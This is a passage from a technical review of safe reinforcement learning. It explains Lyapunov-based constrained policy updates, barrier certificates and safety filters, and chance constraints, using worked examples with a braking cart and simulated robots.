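The cost limit applies to whole episodes, but a learning algorithm usually improves its policy one state at a time. $L$ makes this possible. Let

$$Q_L(s,a) = c(s) + \varepsilon(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s')$$

Averaging $Q_L$ over the baseline's actions gives $L(s)$. The condition on a new policy $\pi$ therefore becomes

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_L(s,a) \;\le\; \varepsilon(s)$$

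In each state, the new policy may exceed the baseline's average $Q_L$ by at most the auxiliary cost.

To continue the example, suppose the starting state has zero cost and $L = 0.5$. The baseline's action leads to states where $L$ is 0.47 on average, and a shortcut leads to states where it is 0.57. The shortcut exceeds the baseline by 0.10, but the allowance is only 0.03. The new policy can therefore take the shortcut with probability 0.3 and must follow the baseline otherwise. The average next value is then $0.7 \times 0.47 + 0.3 \times 0.57 = 0.5$, which equals $L$ at the starting state.

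$L$ is more flexible than a simpler rule that divides the limit equally among the steps, because $L$ already includes the baseline's costs wherever they occur. If no episode lasted longer than ten steps, the simpler rule would let each step add an expected cost of at most 0.05. This would also guarantee the limit, but it would forbid a single high-cost step even if all the others had zero cost. $L$ also depends only on the state, so the agent doesn't have to carry and divide a budget as it does in the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

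### The exact algorithm

Safe policy iteration repeats two steps. First, the algorithm computes the expected reward and cost of the current policy from every state and builds $L$ from them. Then, in each state, it chooses the action probabilities that maximize expected reward while satisfying the rule for that state. The new policy becomes the baseline for the next round.

Chow and colleagues prove by induction that every intermediate policy meets the limit. If the current policy meets the limit, its unused budget is zero or more, so the algorithm can build a valid $L$. The current policy satisfies its own rules, so at least one solution exists, and by the sum above, any solution meets the limit. Expected reward also never falls from one round to the next. If the second policy in the example had an expected cost of 0.4 and took eight steps, the next allowance would be $0.1/8 = 0.0125$ per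 step.

The algorithm may still miss the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to one, but their condition is very strict. Suppose that no episode lasts longer than ten steps and that a step costs at most 1. With an unused budget of 0.3, the condition requires that in every state the baseline and the optimal policy assign any set of actions probabilities that differ by at most

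$$\frac{0.3}{2 \times 10^2} = 0.0015$$

A designer can hardly check this without knowing the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on experiments to show that the results are often nearly optimal.

The exact algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, both to compute $L$ and to apply the rule in each state. It is therefore a planning method for a known model, and the agent doesn't have to act while the algorithm runs. When the agent has to learn from experience, the algorithm can only approximate these steps.

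### Results in the grid world

Chow and colleagues tested both versions on a 25-by-25 grid in which an agent had to reach a destination. Every move used fuel, and 5% of moves took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent could pass through obstacles, but each visit to one added 1 to its cost. The usual limit was an expected five visits per episode.

In the planning tests, the algorithms had the exact transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest possible cost. Obstacles covered between 0% and 50% of the grid. Safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well throughout this range. A variant, safe value iteration, also met the limit, but numerical problems reduced its reward when there were many obstacles. Chow and colleagues' stricter comparison methods, including the one that divides the limit among the steps, hardly improved on the baseline. The Lagrangian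 method, which adds the cost to the reward with an adjustable weight, was nearly optimal in most settings but exceeded the limit as obstacles became more common.

Linear programming can find the optimal policy of a known CMDP, but it is slow for large problems. On a 60-by-60 grid, it took more than 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds (about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each).

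The learning tests used neural networks instead of a known model. Safe DQN and safe DPI are strictly model-free because they never estimate transition probabilities. One network estimates future reward, a second future cost, and a third the number of remaining steps. The estimate of $L$ is the predicted cost plus $\varepsilon$ times the predicted number of steps. The algorithm solves the rule for a batch of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions.

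Chow and colleagues started these tests from a randomized policy that didn't have to meet the limit, so the proof didn't apply to the beginning of training. They report that once an algorithm had found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe. Both algorithms earned good rewards, in some cases close to those of learners without a cost limit. The Lagrangian method often earned less and was more likely to exceed the limit during training, even though the experimenters had searched extensively for a good weight. These results are averages over 20 trials, so individual runs could still have exceeded the limit.

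### What estimation does to the guarantee

With a known model, the condition on $L$ holds exactly. A neural network may satisfy it only approximately, and small errors add up over an episode. Suppose the average next value of $L$, plus the current cost, exceeds $L(s)$ by as much as $e$ at each step. Repeating the sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(s_t)\right] \;\le\; \xi + e\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau]$$

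In the example, an error of 0.03 on each of ten steps could raise the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.8. The estimated value at the start may also be wrong, and the policy network may imitate the permitted actions imperfectly. A learner can correct some of these errors with more data, but the most dangerous ones are likely to occur early, when it has little.

The learner may have to estimate even the baseline's cost. If each episode costs either 0 or 1 and the true average is 0.2, the standard error after 64 episodes is 0.05. The estimate of the unused budget could then be 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0.3. The learner can collect this data by running the baseline, but it has to do so before it knows how much additional cost the limit allows.

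### Continuous actions

The 2018 algorithms mainly choose from a finite list of actions, but a robot's speed or steering angle can take any value in a range. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to such problems in two ways.

The first, parameter projection, constrains each update of the policy network's parameters. Since there are infinitely many states, the algorithm replaces the separate rule for each state with a linear approximation averaged over sampled states. This loses much of the advantage of separate rules, because caution in one state can offset a violation in another. Chow and colleagues show that the resulting constraint is equivalent to the one in constrained policy optimization, an earlier algorithm that doesn't use Lyapunov functions.

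The second, action projection, corrects each action before the agent takes it. Let $u$ be the action the network proposes, $b$ the baseline's action, and $g$ the rate at which $Q_L$ changes with the action near $b$. The algorithm finds the closest action to $u$ that respects the linear approximation:

$$a = u - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top (u-b) - \varepsilon}{g^\top g}\right)$$

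(The paper has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would push the action further past the limit.)

Suppose a robot's baseline speed in some state is 1 metre per second, and each additional metre per second raises $Q_L$ by 0.1. If the network outputs 1.5 and the allowance is 0.03, then $\lambda = (0.05 - 0.03)/0.01 = 2$ and the robot drives at 1.3. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated slope, which may be wrong far from the baseline's action.

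This correction resembles a post-shield, but it enforces a weaker requirement. Kushwaha and Biron write that projection enforces safety more strictly when the agent acts, but in this method an action that passes can still cause a violation, because each correction enforces only an estimated limit on expected future cost. They also warn that projection can bias the learning updates and make the agent explore too little.

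Chow and colleagues include an emergency rule for when a policy exceeds the cost limit. The algorithm temporarily ignores the reward and changes the policy only to lower the cost. This helps the learner recover, but the rule applies only after the algorithm has produced an unsafe policy. A designer can also set a stricter limit in training to leave a margin.

### Simulated robots

Their tests used simulated robots with generous limits:

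| Task | What counts as a cost | Longest episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | each step at a speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
| Point-Circle | each step outside a central strip | 65 steps | 7 |
| Point-Gather | each bomb collected | 15 steps | 2 or 4 |
| Ant-Gather | each bomb collected | 500 steps | 5 or 10 |

In the last two rows, the higher limits applied to versions based on DDPG, an algorithm that reuses old data, and the lower limits applied to versions based on PPO. In HalfCheetah-Safe, a robot could run too fast on 50 of its 200 steps in every episode and still meet the requirement.

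The Lyapunov-based learners quickly settled below the limits, while learners without a constraint exceeded them. The cost of the Lagrangian method fluctuated around the limit. In Point-Circle with DDPG, it earned much more reward than the Lyapunov-based methods but exceeded the limit more often. With PPO on the same task, it did about as well as they did. On the other tasks, it either earned clearly less reward than one of the Lyapunov-based methods or exceeded the limit during training when they didn't. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and with fewer violations of the limit. PPO generally controlled costs better than DDPG but learned more slowly.

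For every method, the experimenters tried many settings and reported the best one, judged by reward and cost together. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results are weaker evidence about safe exploration, because the discarded training runs could also do damage on a real machine.

### A robot in an office

In a more realistic test, a robot had to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away using noisy distance sensors. The cost measured its speed during collisions, so it could touch a wall gently but not ram it. Chow and colleagues trained the robot in a simulator and counted an attempt as successful if it reached the goal before using up its collision allowance.

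The Lyapunov-based learners succeeded more often than the Lagrangian and unconstrained ones, but all of the methods, including the Lyapunov-based ones, settled on policies whose cost was above the limit. The guarantee of the exact algorithm therefore did not carry over to this task, even at the end of training. Chow and colleagues blame estimation errors, randomness and a limit that was too strict.

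They then ran one of the learned policies, trained with action projection, on a real Fetch robot in an office. It travelled 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and past people. The robot avoided obstacles reliably and sometimes stopped when it couldn't find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. This is encouraging evidence about the finished policy, but it doesn't show whether exploration is safe, because the robot wasn't exploring in the office.

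### When a limit on the average is enough

Even the exact guarantee limits only the average cost, so it allows violations in individual episodes. With a limit of 0.5 per episode and a cost of 1 per violation, there could be 500 violations in 1,000 training episodes. This would be unacceptable if one violation could injure somebody.

Many costs matter mainly in total. A factory may accept a certain amount of wear per machine, and a delivery company may care about its average fuel use. Chow and colleagues describe a maintenance problem in which a system can tolerate a certain average number of visits to a hazardous region. Forbidding every visit would be needlessly strict. They also argue that safety is often more naturally defined over a whole trajectory than for each state and action. A designer who cares about the probability of any violation can add a bit to the state that records whether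 one has occurred, and assign a cost of 1 to the first violation only. The expected cost then equals that probability.

The assumption of a safe baseline is harder to defend. Chow and colleagues suggest using the policy with the lowest expected cost, but finding that policy requires either a model or potentially harmful experience. The method is most convincing when engineers already have a cautious controller and enough records to estimate its cost, because the induction must start from a safe policy. Kushwaha and Biron list this dependence as an open problem, especially for real robots, where failures and resets are expensive.

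### Later Lyapunov-based learners

Most recent work has returned to Lyapunov functions in the control-theory sense. In Kushwaha and Biron's classification, only the 2018 and 2019 papers use Lyapunov functions to define the permitted policies of a CMDP. Most of the six 2025 methods in their summary use a Lyapunov function in the reward or the training loss. For example, Xia and co-authors add a Lyapunov term to the reward of a learner that steers a simulated boat. Ugurlu and co-authors use a Lyapunov penalty for a quadrotor, and Hao and co-authors constrain the training loss of a controller for a small power grid.

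Some of these methods, including Hao's, resemble one that Chang and co-authors published in 2021, in which a neural network learns $V$ from experience. For $N$ sampled states $s_i$, each followed by $s_i'$ after a time $\Delta t$, the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max\big(0, -V(s_i)\big) + \max\left(0, \frac{V(s_i') - V(s_i)}{\Delta t}\right)\right] + V(s^*)^2$$

The first term penalizes negative values of $V$, the second penalizes increases, and the last penalizes a value other than zero at the desired state. This loss doesn't require a model, but a loss of zero shows only that $V$ never rose or became negative at the sampled states, and noise can distort the measured changes. Kushwaha and Biron warn that learned functions of this kind may fail on states unlike those in the training data, and note that methods that put the Lyapunov condition in the reward usually allow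 violations. Their summary gives the test system for each 2025 method but no violation rates, so it provides no evidence that these learners are safer during training than the earlier ones.

An aerospace method by Chen and co-authors derives a Lyapunov function from a model with simplified equations of motion, and uses data to bound the difference between the model and the real dynamics. In Kushwaha and Biron's review, the most active area since 2022 has been combining Lyapunov functions with barrier functions. The Lyapunov function guides the system towards a desired state, and the barrier function keeps it inside a safe set on the way.

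## How do barrier certificates work, and how much of a model do they need?

The Lyapunov functions of Chow and colleagues limit the cost of an episode only on average, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. A barrier certificate applies to every step of every run. It consists of a function $h$ of the state, which defines a set of safe states, and a condition on how fast $h$ may fall.

### Staying above zero

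Let $C$ be the set of states where $h(s) \ge 0$. The designer chooses $h$ so that $C$ contains the starting state and no forbidden states. In addition, every state in $C$ must have at least one action for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, h(s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If an action has several possible outcomes, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

An agent that takes only such actions never leaves $C$. It starts with $h(s_0) \ge 0$, and whenever $h(s_t)$ is nonnegative, so is $(1-\alpha)h(s_t)$, and therefore $h(s_{t+1})$ too. Over $t$ steps this gives

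$$h(s_t) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)^t\, h(s_0) \;\ge\; 0$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the share of the remaining margin that the agent may use in one step. If $\alpha$ is 1, the agent may use the whole margin, and if $\alpha$ is 0, it may use none, so $h$ can never fall.

Control engineers often use the term "barrier certificate" only for a system whose policy is already fixed. When they use $h$ to choose actions, they call it a control barrier function.

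### The cart's certificate

For the cart, a suitable function is

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

This is the number of free cells that would remain if the cart braked to a standstill. Braking therefore leaves it unchanged:

$$d-(v-1)-\frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2} \;=\; d-\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

Holding the speed lowers $h$ by $v$, and accelerating lowers it by $2v+1$, except at speed 3, where accelerating is the same as holding.

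| State | $h$ now | $h$ after braking / holding / accelerating | Permitted at $\alpha=1$ | Permitted at $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(9,3)$ | 6 | 6 / 3 / 3 | all three | all three |
| $(6,3)$ | 3 | 3 / 0 / 0 | all three | brake |
| $(5,3)$ | 2 | 2 / −1 / −1 | brake | brake |
| $(5,2)$ | 4 | 4 / 2 / −1 | brake, hold | brake, hold |
| $(3,2)$ | 2 | 2 / 0 / −3 | brake, hold | brake |

With $\alpha = 1$, the rule permits exactly the same actions as the shield from the safety game, and $C$ is the winning region. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a cart at full speed has to start braking eight cells from the wall instead of five. Because $h$ is a whole number and can lose at most half its value in a step, a positive $h$ never reaches zero, and the cart always keeps at least one free cell. This margin absorbs one unexpected slip of a cell, but not a series of them. The drawback is that the cart can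 never drive right up to the wall.

Finding a certificate is usually the hard part, and a valid one may still be much too strict. The distance alone, $h = d$, is nonnegative in every state without a crash, but it is not a valid certificate because no action keeps it nonnegative at $(0,2)$. The function $h = d - v^2$ is valid, since braking raises it by $v$, but it requires nine free cells at speed 3, although three are enough.

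### The safety filter

A certificate becomes a safety device when a filter checks each action against it. Let $u$ be the action the agent proposes, and $\hat s(s,a)$ the predicted next state. The filter solves

$$\min_a \; \lVert a-u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(\hat s(s,a)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max}$$

The filter returns the permitted action closest to the agent's own choice. If the cart at $(3,2)$ tries to accelerate and $\alpha$ is 1, the filter makes it hold its speed, whereas a post-shield that chooses an arbitrary substitute might brake.

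With continuous actions, the correction can be very small. Suppose $h$ is 4, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and an acceleration of $a$ leads to a next value of $3-a$. The condition $3-a \ge 2$ permits accelerations up to 1, so the filter reduces a proposal of 1.8 to 1 and leaves a proposal of 0.4 unchanged. When $h$ and the prediction are linear in the action, the problem is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve within one control period.

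The filter needs a prediction of the next state for every action it considers. A model is therefore needed both to show beforehand that every state in $C$ has a permitted action and to find such an action at each step. Methods called "model-free" often replace the model for only one of these tasks, or replace its equations with another predictor.

### A rough model corrected by data

Cheng and colleagues start from an engineer's rough equations and learn the remainder $d(s)$ with a Gaussian process, which fits a function to data and estimates the uncertainty at each point. After each step, the agent subtracts the rough prediction from the state it observes to get one measurement of $d(s)$. For any state, the Gaussian process returns a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, and the method assumes that $d(s)$ lies within $k\sigma(s)$ of the mean.

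The filter uses the worst value in that range. For a linear certificate $h(s) = p^\top s + q$, an action passes if

$$p^\top\big(f(s)+g(s)a+\mu(s)\big) - k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s) + q \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,h(s) - \epsilon$$

The slack $\epsilon$ is normally zero. It lets the filter return an action when none meets the condition, and its penalty is large enough that the filter uses it only then. Cheng and colleagues prove that if slack is never needed, the agent stays in $C$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the true value falls outside the range. If the slack can reach $\epsilon$, the agent is guaranteed only to stay in the larger set where $h \ge -\epsilon/\alpha$.

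In the first test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright while the rough model overstated its mass and length by 40%. The filtered learners never left the safe range, but the unfiltered ones went far outside it during training. In the second test, a learner controlled the fourth of five cars on a straight road and tried to save fuel. Its model ignored drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. The car always kept the required gap of 2 metres with the filter, but almost every trial without it had collisions, even late in training.

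These are good results, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. As the paper defines the pendulum, the wrong mass and length also change the effect of a given torque, by a factor of about 2.7. A remainder that depends only on the state can't represent that error. The theorem's probability is also limited, because a range of two standard deviations covers the true value about 95% of the time at a single state, and a run passes through many states. If each range failed independently with probability 0.05, at least one would fail in 99.4% of runs of 100 steps. Most failures far from the boundary would be harmless, but a guarantee for the whole run requires the ranges at all visited states to hold at once. In the first episode, before there are any data, the designer has to guess their width.

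The method also assumes that a valid certificate is already available. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption because certificates are difficult to compute.

By the end of the pendulum test, the filter no longer had to intervene, because the learner had updated its policy around the corrected actions rather than its original proposals. But a filter doesn't automatically teach the agent anything. *CBF-RL* (2025) compared ways of training a simulated robot to move among round obstacles. Agents trained with only a filter stayed safe throughout training but did markedly worse without it afterwards. Agents that also received a safety term in the reward could reach the goal without the filter.

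### Learning the model and the certificate together

If nobody can supply equations or a certificate, the agent may be able to learn both, provided it starts with a safe policy, even a useless one. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) takes this approach. The user specifies which states are forbidden, but not which other states inevitably lead to them.

Their certificate is a neural network with two of its properties built in:

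$$h(s) = 1 - \log\left(1+e^{F(s)-F(s_0)}\right) - B(s)$$

Here $F$ is the network and $B$ is a hand-written function that is near zero in typical safe states and above 1 in forbidden ones. At the starting state $s_0$, $h$ is about $1-\log 2 \approx 0.31$, which is positive. In a forbidden state, $h$ is negative whatever the network has learned. Training only has to establish the third property, that the current policy never leads from a state with $h \ge 0$ to one with $h < 0$.

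To train the certificate network, the program searches for the states in $C$ where the property fails worst and adjusts the network to correct them. This requires predictions, which come from several other neural networks trained on the agent's own transitions. Where these networks disagree, the certificate has to hold for all of their predictions.

In each iteration, the agent explores with a noisy version of its certified policy and takes an action only if every predicted outcome stays inside $C$. If none of the sampled actions passes, it uses the certified policy without the noise. It then retrains the prediction networks, fits a new certificate, and improves the policy within the new limits. As the networks improve, their predictions differ less, so the certificate can cover more states. A term in the loss also encourages each new safe set to include the previous one.

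Luo and Ma tested this on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best behaviour lies close to the safety limit. For example, one task rewards swinging the pole as far as possible but ends in failure if the pole comes close to horizontal. The method had no violations in any of its four runs per task. The four comparison methods had many, and needed at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum. Two of them had also been trained beforehand on 40,000 recorded steps, and the unsafe steps among these weren't counted as violations. An ordinary learner without safety constraints earned more reward than Luo and Ma's method on two of the tasks.

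In another experiment, Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with one they had written by hand, and the agent earned little reward and had many safety violations. They suspect the fallback policy sometimes couldn't find an action that stayed in $C$.

Luo and Ma's induction assumes that the true next state always lies among the predicted ones. A handful of networks can't guarantee this, particularly in states unlike any in the data, and Luo and Ma say they don't offer a formal guarantee for the whole method. Their tests used systems with only two to four state variables. In larger systems, they found it harder to learn accurate predictions, even for familiar states.

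*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a filter that uses a learned model and adds a margin for the model's errors. On a cart and pole, the margin was about 0.001, and the lowest value of $h$ in an episode rose above zero within the first 20,000 training steps. On two simulated walking robots, the lowest value stayed around −7.8 and −18.8 throughout training. The learned model fitted these robots so poorly that the filter's conditions were trivially satisfied, and the filter never enforced the speed limit. The software ran normally in both cases, so a designer should monitor $h$ during training as well as checking that the filter is on.

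### Asking a simulator

Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulator in place of equations. Their method protects robots that move in a plane among obstacles. It calls its certificate a safety index and reverses the sign, so that low values are safe. In the notation used here, a simple version is

$$h = d - k\,w - d_{\min} - \sigma$$

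where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $w$ the speed at which the robot approaches it, $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, and $\sigma$ an extra margin.

The constant $k$ has to be large enough that the robot can always stop $h$ from falling further. For this version, their design rule reduces to

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{v_{\max}}{a_{\text{brake}}}$$

which is the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs a $k$ of at least 2 seconds. Heading for an obstacle at full speed, it must keep 4 metres beyond the minimum distance, although it could stop in 2. The index in their tests uses squared distances, but the principle is the same. When they used the distance alone, they found an unsafe state in which no action at all improved the index, which is the same defect as $h = d$ has for the cart.

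The filter searches for a safe action by trying actions in the simulator, because it has no formula for the next state and so cannot solve a quadratic program. It moves away from the agent's unsafe proposal in several random directions, doubling its steps until the simulator shows a safe outcome. It then locates the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving and executes the safe action closest to the proposal. If no direction leads to a safe action, it searches increasingly fine grids of actions until it finds one.

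This takes a lot of simulation, which accounted for 98% of the filter's computing time. Searching in ten directions instead of three took about three times as long and raised the agent's reward by roughly a third.

The tests used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The agents had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding marked areas or pillars. With the filter, the agents had no violations in training, and their reward averaged 95% of what leading safe-learning methods achieved. The comparison methods that learn to respect a cost limit continued to have violations, even with the limit set to zero. The filter also worked for a four-legged robot with 12 control inputs. In all of these tests, the predictions came from the same simulator that served as the environment, so they were exact.

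Zhao, He and Liu's method needs a simulator that can start from the robot's current state. They call the method model-free because it has no equations, but the simulator is a model, and the design rule also requires the robot's top speed and braking power. They suggest that a neural network trained on data could replace the simulator. The proof would then apply to the network's predictions, and errors in those predictions would need separate treatment.

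The proof also assumes that only one obstacle is critical at a time and that the time between decisions is close to zero. The second assumption is unrealistic, since a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and makes ten decisions per second travels 20 centimetres between decisions. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to realistic time steps and adds a procedure that brings a robot back to the safe set if it starts outside.

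### Learning from transitions alone

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, do without predictions altogether, which makes their method model-free in the strict sense. A neural network learns $h$ from the transitions that the agent has experienced. In its simplest form, such a loss contains the term

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\;(1-\alpha)\,h(s_i)-h(s_i')\Big)$$

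for recorded steps from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ that start in $C$, and further terms that push $h$ below zero in unsafe states and above it in safe ones. Yang and colleagues compare $h$ over several steps as well as one, which makes the estimate less dependent on the network's own errors but noisier. They then train the policy to satisfy the condition, and reweight the old data to allow for the policy having changed since the agent collected them.

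In tests on standard control problems, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving, the reported violations were "near-zero". Getting to zero would be hard because the network learns where the danger is from transitions into danger, which the agent has to experience unless somebody supplies them.

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, even after training, an agent warned only by penalties after violations cannot settle on a perfectly safe policy. Once the violations stop, so do the penalties, and the agent loses its knowledge of the danger.

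### When no permitted action is left

A filter may reach a state where no available action satisfies its condition. One cause is a certificate that ignores the limits of the machine's motors or brakes. If the cart could stop instantly, $h = d$ would be a valid certificate. With the real brakes, a filter using this function can let the cart reach $(0,2)$, where every available action is unsafe. Adding slack to the condition doesn't help there, because it only lets the filter pick the least bad of them.

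Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose a slippery floor may carry the moving cart one cell further than predicted. With the original certificate, the filter can then count on a value of only $h-1$ after braking, so braking meets the condition only if

$$h - 1 \ge (1-\alpha)\,h, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

At $h = 0$ the filter has no permitted action for a moving cart, so the guarantee no longer holds. The stricter function $d - v^2$ avoids this problem because braking raises it by at least 1 while the cart is moving, which makes up for the slip. A certificate that would seem needlessly restrictive with a perfect model can therefore be the better choice when the model may be wrong.

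Sometimes a strict filter permits an action, but the agent still makes no progress toward its goal. Kushwaha and Biron list this problem, called deadlock, among the open problems of strict filters, alongside cases where no action is permitted. If a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar and the agent keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the safe action closest to that proposal may be to stop, and the robot will then stay in front of the pillar forever.

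The most promising way to handle actuator limits is to build the certificate from a backup policy, like the one in Bastani's shield. The value of $h$ at a state is the smallest safety margin the machine would have if the backup policy took over immediately. The policy must also bring the machine, within a set time, to a small region known to be safe. If the cart's backup policy is to brake, $h$ is exactly $d - v(v-1)/2$, the distance left after braking. Some action always satisfies the condition, because the backup policy's action does, and the policy is built to respect the motors' limits.

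*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the backup policy to bring the machine back to safety from as many states as possible. An engineer has to certify only the small region where a simple linear controller takes over at the end. The neural network that steers the machine there needs no proof, because the filter simulates what it would do from the current state. A second round of training produces the policy for the actual task, with the filter as the network's last layer.

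They report 100% safety and better performance than all the comparison methods on two tasks, keeping a simulated vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor in a loop. The quadrotor has ten state variables, which is a lot for a method with a safety proof. But the guarantee requires exact, deterministic equations of motion and sufficiently frequent decisions. The first round of training has no safety filter, so it should be done in simulation.

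### Proving that a learned certificate is right

A neural network can satisfy the barrier condition at every state in its training data and violate it at a state in between. To rule this out by sampling, the designer must know how quickly $h(s') - (1-\alpha)h(s)$ can change between states. Suppose that this quantity is at least 0.1 at every sample and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. The condition then holds everywhere if every state lies within 0.01 of a sample. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, this takes a grid with 50 samples along each variable. The total grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grids of Brorholt and colleagues, and ten variables need about $10^{17}$ samples.

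In formal verification, a program searches for a counterexample, meaning a state with $h(s) \ge 0$ from which the controller leads to a state that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the network trains on it and the search begins again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid everywhere. Luo and Ma's program also searches for bad states, but it proves nothing when it fails to find any.

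Much of the work aims to reduce the computation the search requires. *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (2023) turns the search for counterexamples into an optimisation over polynomials and the final check into linear matrix inequalities, which computers can solve efficiently. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (2025), Zhao, Ren and colleagues alternate between training a controller and verifying its certificate until the proof succeeds. The proof covers only the final controller, not the earlier versions that failed the check. Even so, Yun and colleagues consider the computation needed to find and verify an explicit certificate the main obstacle for larger systems, because it grows so quickly with the number of state variables.

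Verifying a filter also requires a model, even if the filter was trained without one, because a proof about the next state has to use some description of how actions lead to next states. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter from data alone but gives it the form of a small quadratic program, so that its safety can be checked mathematically after training. The filter is safe if the minimum of a certain optimisation problem is nonnegative. That minimum is hard to compute, so the method solves an easier problem to get a lower bound on it. If the bound is nonnegative, then from every state in a given set, the filter keeps the next state within its limits whatever action the agent proposes. If the bound is negative, the check is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be nonnegative. Because the check comes after training, it can't protect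 the machine while the filter is still learning.

A designer without such a description can still seek a statistical guarantee that violations are unlikely, though not that they never happen. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) looks for an approximate certificate, which marks the states from which the risk of a violation is below a chosen level. It fits linear functions to sampled trajectories to obtain upper and lower bounds on the certificate that hold with a stated confidence.

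## What do chance constraints promise while the agent is still learning?

For an agent without a model, a chance constraint is a more realistic goal than ruling out every violation. How much protection it gives depends on the period it covers and on whether it applies to every policy the agent tries during training or only to the final one.

### One step, one episode, one training run

Even in an episode of only 100 steps, an independent risk of 0.001 per step adds up to

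$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

If an episode has 100 steps and violations are independent across steps, a limit of 0.001 per step allows violations in almost one episode in ten. Without independence, the probability of a violation during an episode can be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1. It is lowest when the violations all fall in the same few episodes, for example because a faulty sensor makes every step of an episode unsafe, and highest when no episode contains more than one violation.

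Risk also adds up over a training run. To keep the probability of any failure in 10,000 training episodes below 5%, the designer would have to limit the failure probability of each episode to about 0.000005.

### Equal averages, unequal risks

An expected-cost limit treats frequent single violations and rare long series of violations alike if their average is the same. A limit of 0.1 violations per episode allows one policy to commit a single violation in 10% of its episodes and another to commit 100 violations in 0.1% of them. Treating the two policies as equal makes sense if a violation only scratches a wall, but if a single violation destroys the robot, the second policy is a hundred times less likely to destroy it in any given episode.

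The difference disappears if the episode ends at the first violation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) both use this rule. The rule also suits real machines, which often have to stop for repairs after a failure.

### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

A probabilistic shield with a table of transition probabilities can compute the risk of an action that nobody has tried. An agent without a model has to estimate the risk from its own episodes, using only whether a violation occurred in each one. An episode in which a robot almost crashed therefore counts the same as one in which it was never in danger.

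When failures are rare, almost all of the data look alike. If the probability of failure is 0.001, a batch of 64 episodes contains no failure 94% of the time, and the agent then has no evidence about which actions to avoid. Let $p$ be the probability of failure and $n$ the number of episodes. The standard error of the estimated failure rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

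Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, an agent needs about 100 failures to estimate its failure rate to within 10%, however rare failures are. This takes 1,000 episodes if $p$ is 0.1 and 100,000 if $p$ is 0.001. A long run without failures puts an upper limit on $p$, as in the tests of finished shields, but the agent can't learn from it how to lower its risk further.

Most algorithms therefore limit the expected number of violations instead of the probability of a violation. The expected number bounds that probability, and the algorithms can learn it like a reward. The two most common ways to keep it below the limit are a penalty whose weight changes during training and a network that predicts failures.

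### One primal-dual update

Primal-dual methods, which include the Lagrangian methods that Chow and colleagues used for comparison, combine reward and risk in one expression:

$$V_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi) - \xi\big)$$

$V_R$ is the expected reward of the policy, $V_C$ its expected number of violations, and $\xi$ the limit. The weight $\lambda$ is never negative. In each round, the agent runs its policy for a batch of episodes and counts the violations. The algorithm then changes the policy to increase the expression, and updates the weight with a step size $\eta$:

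$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat V_C - \xi)\big)$$

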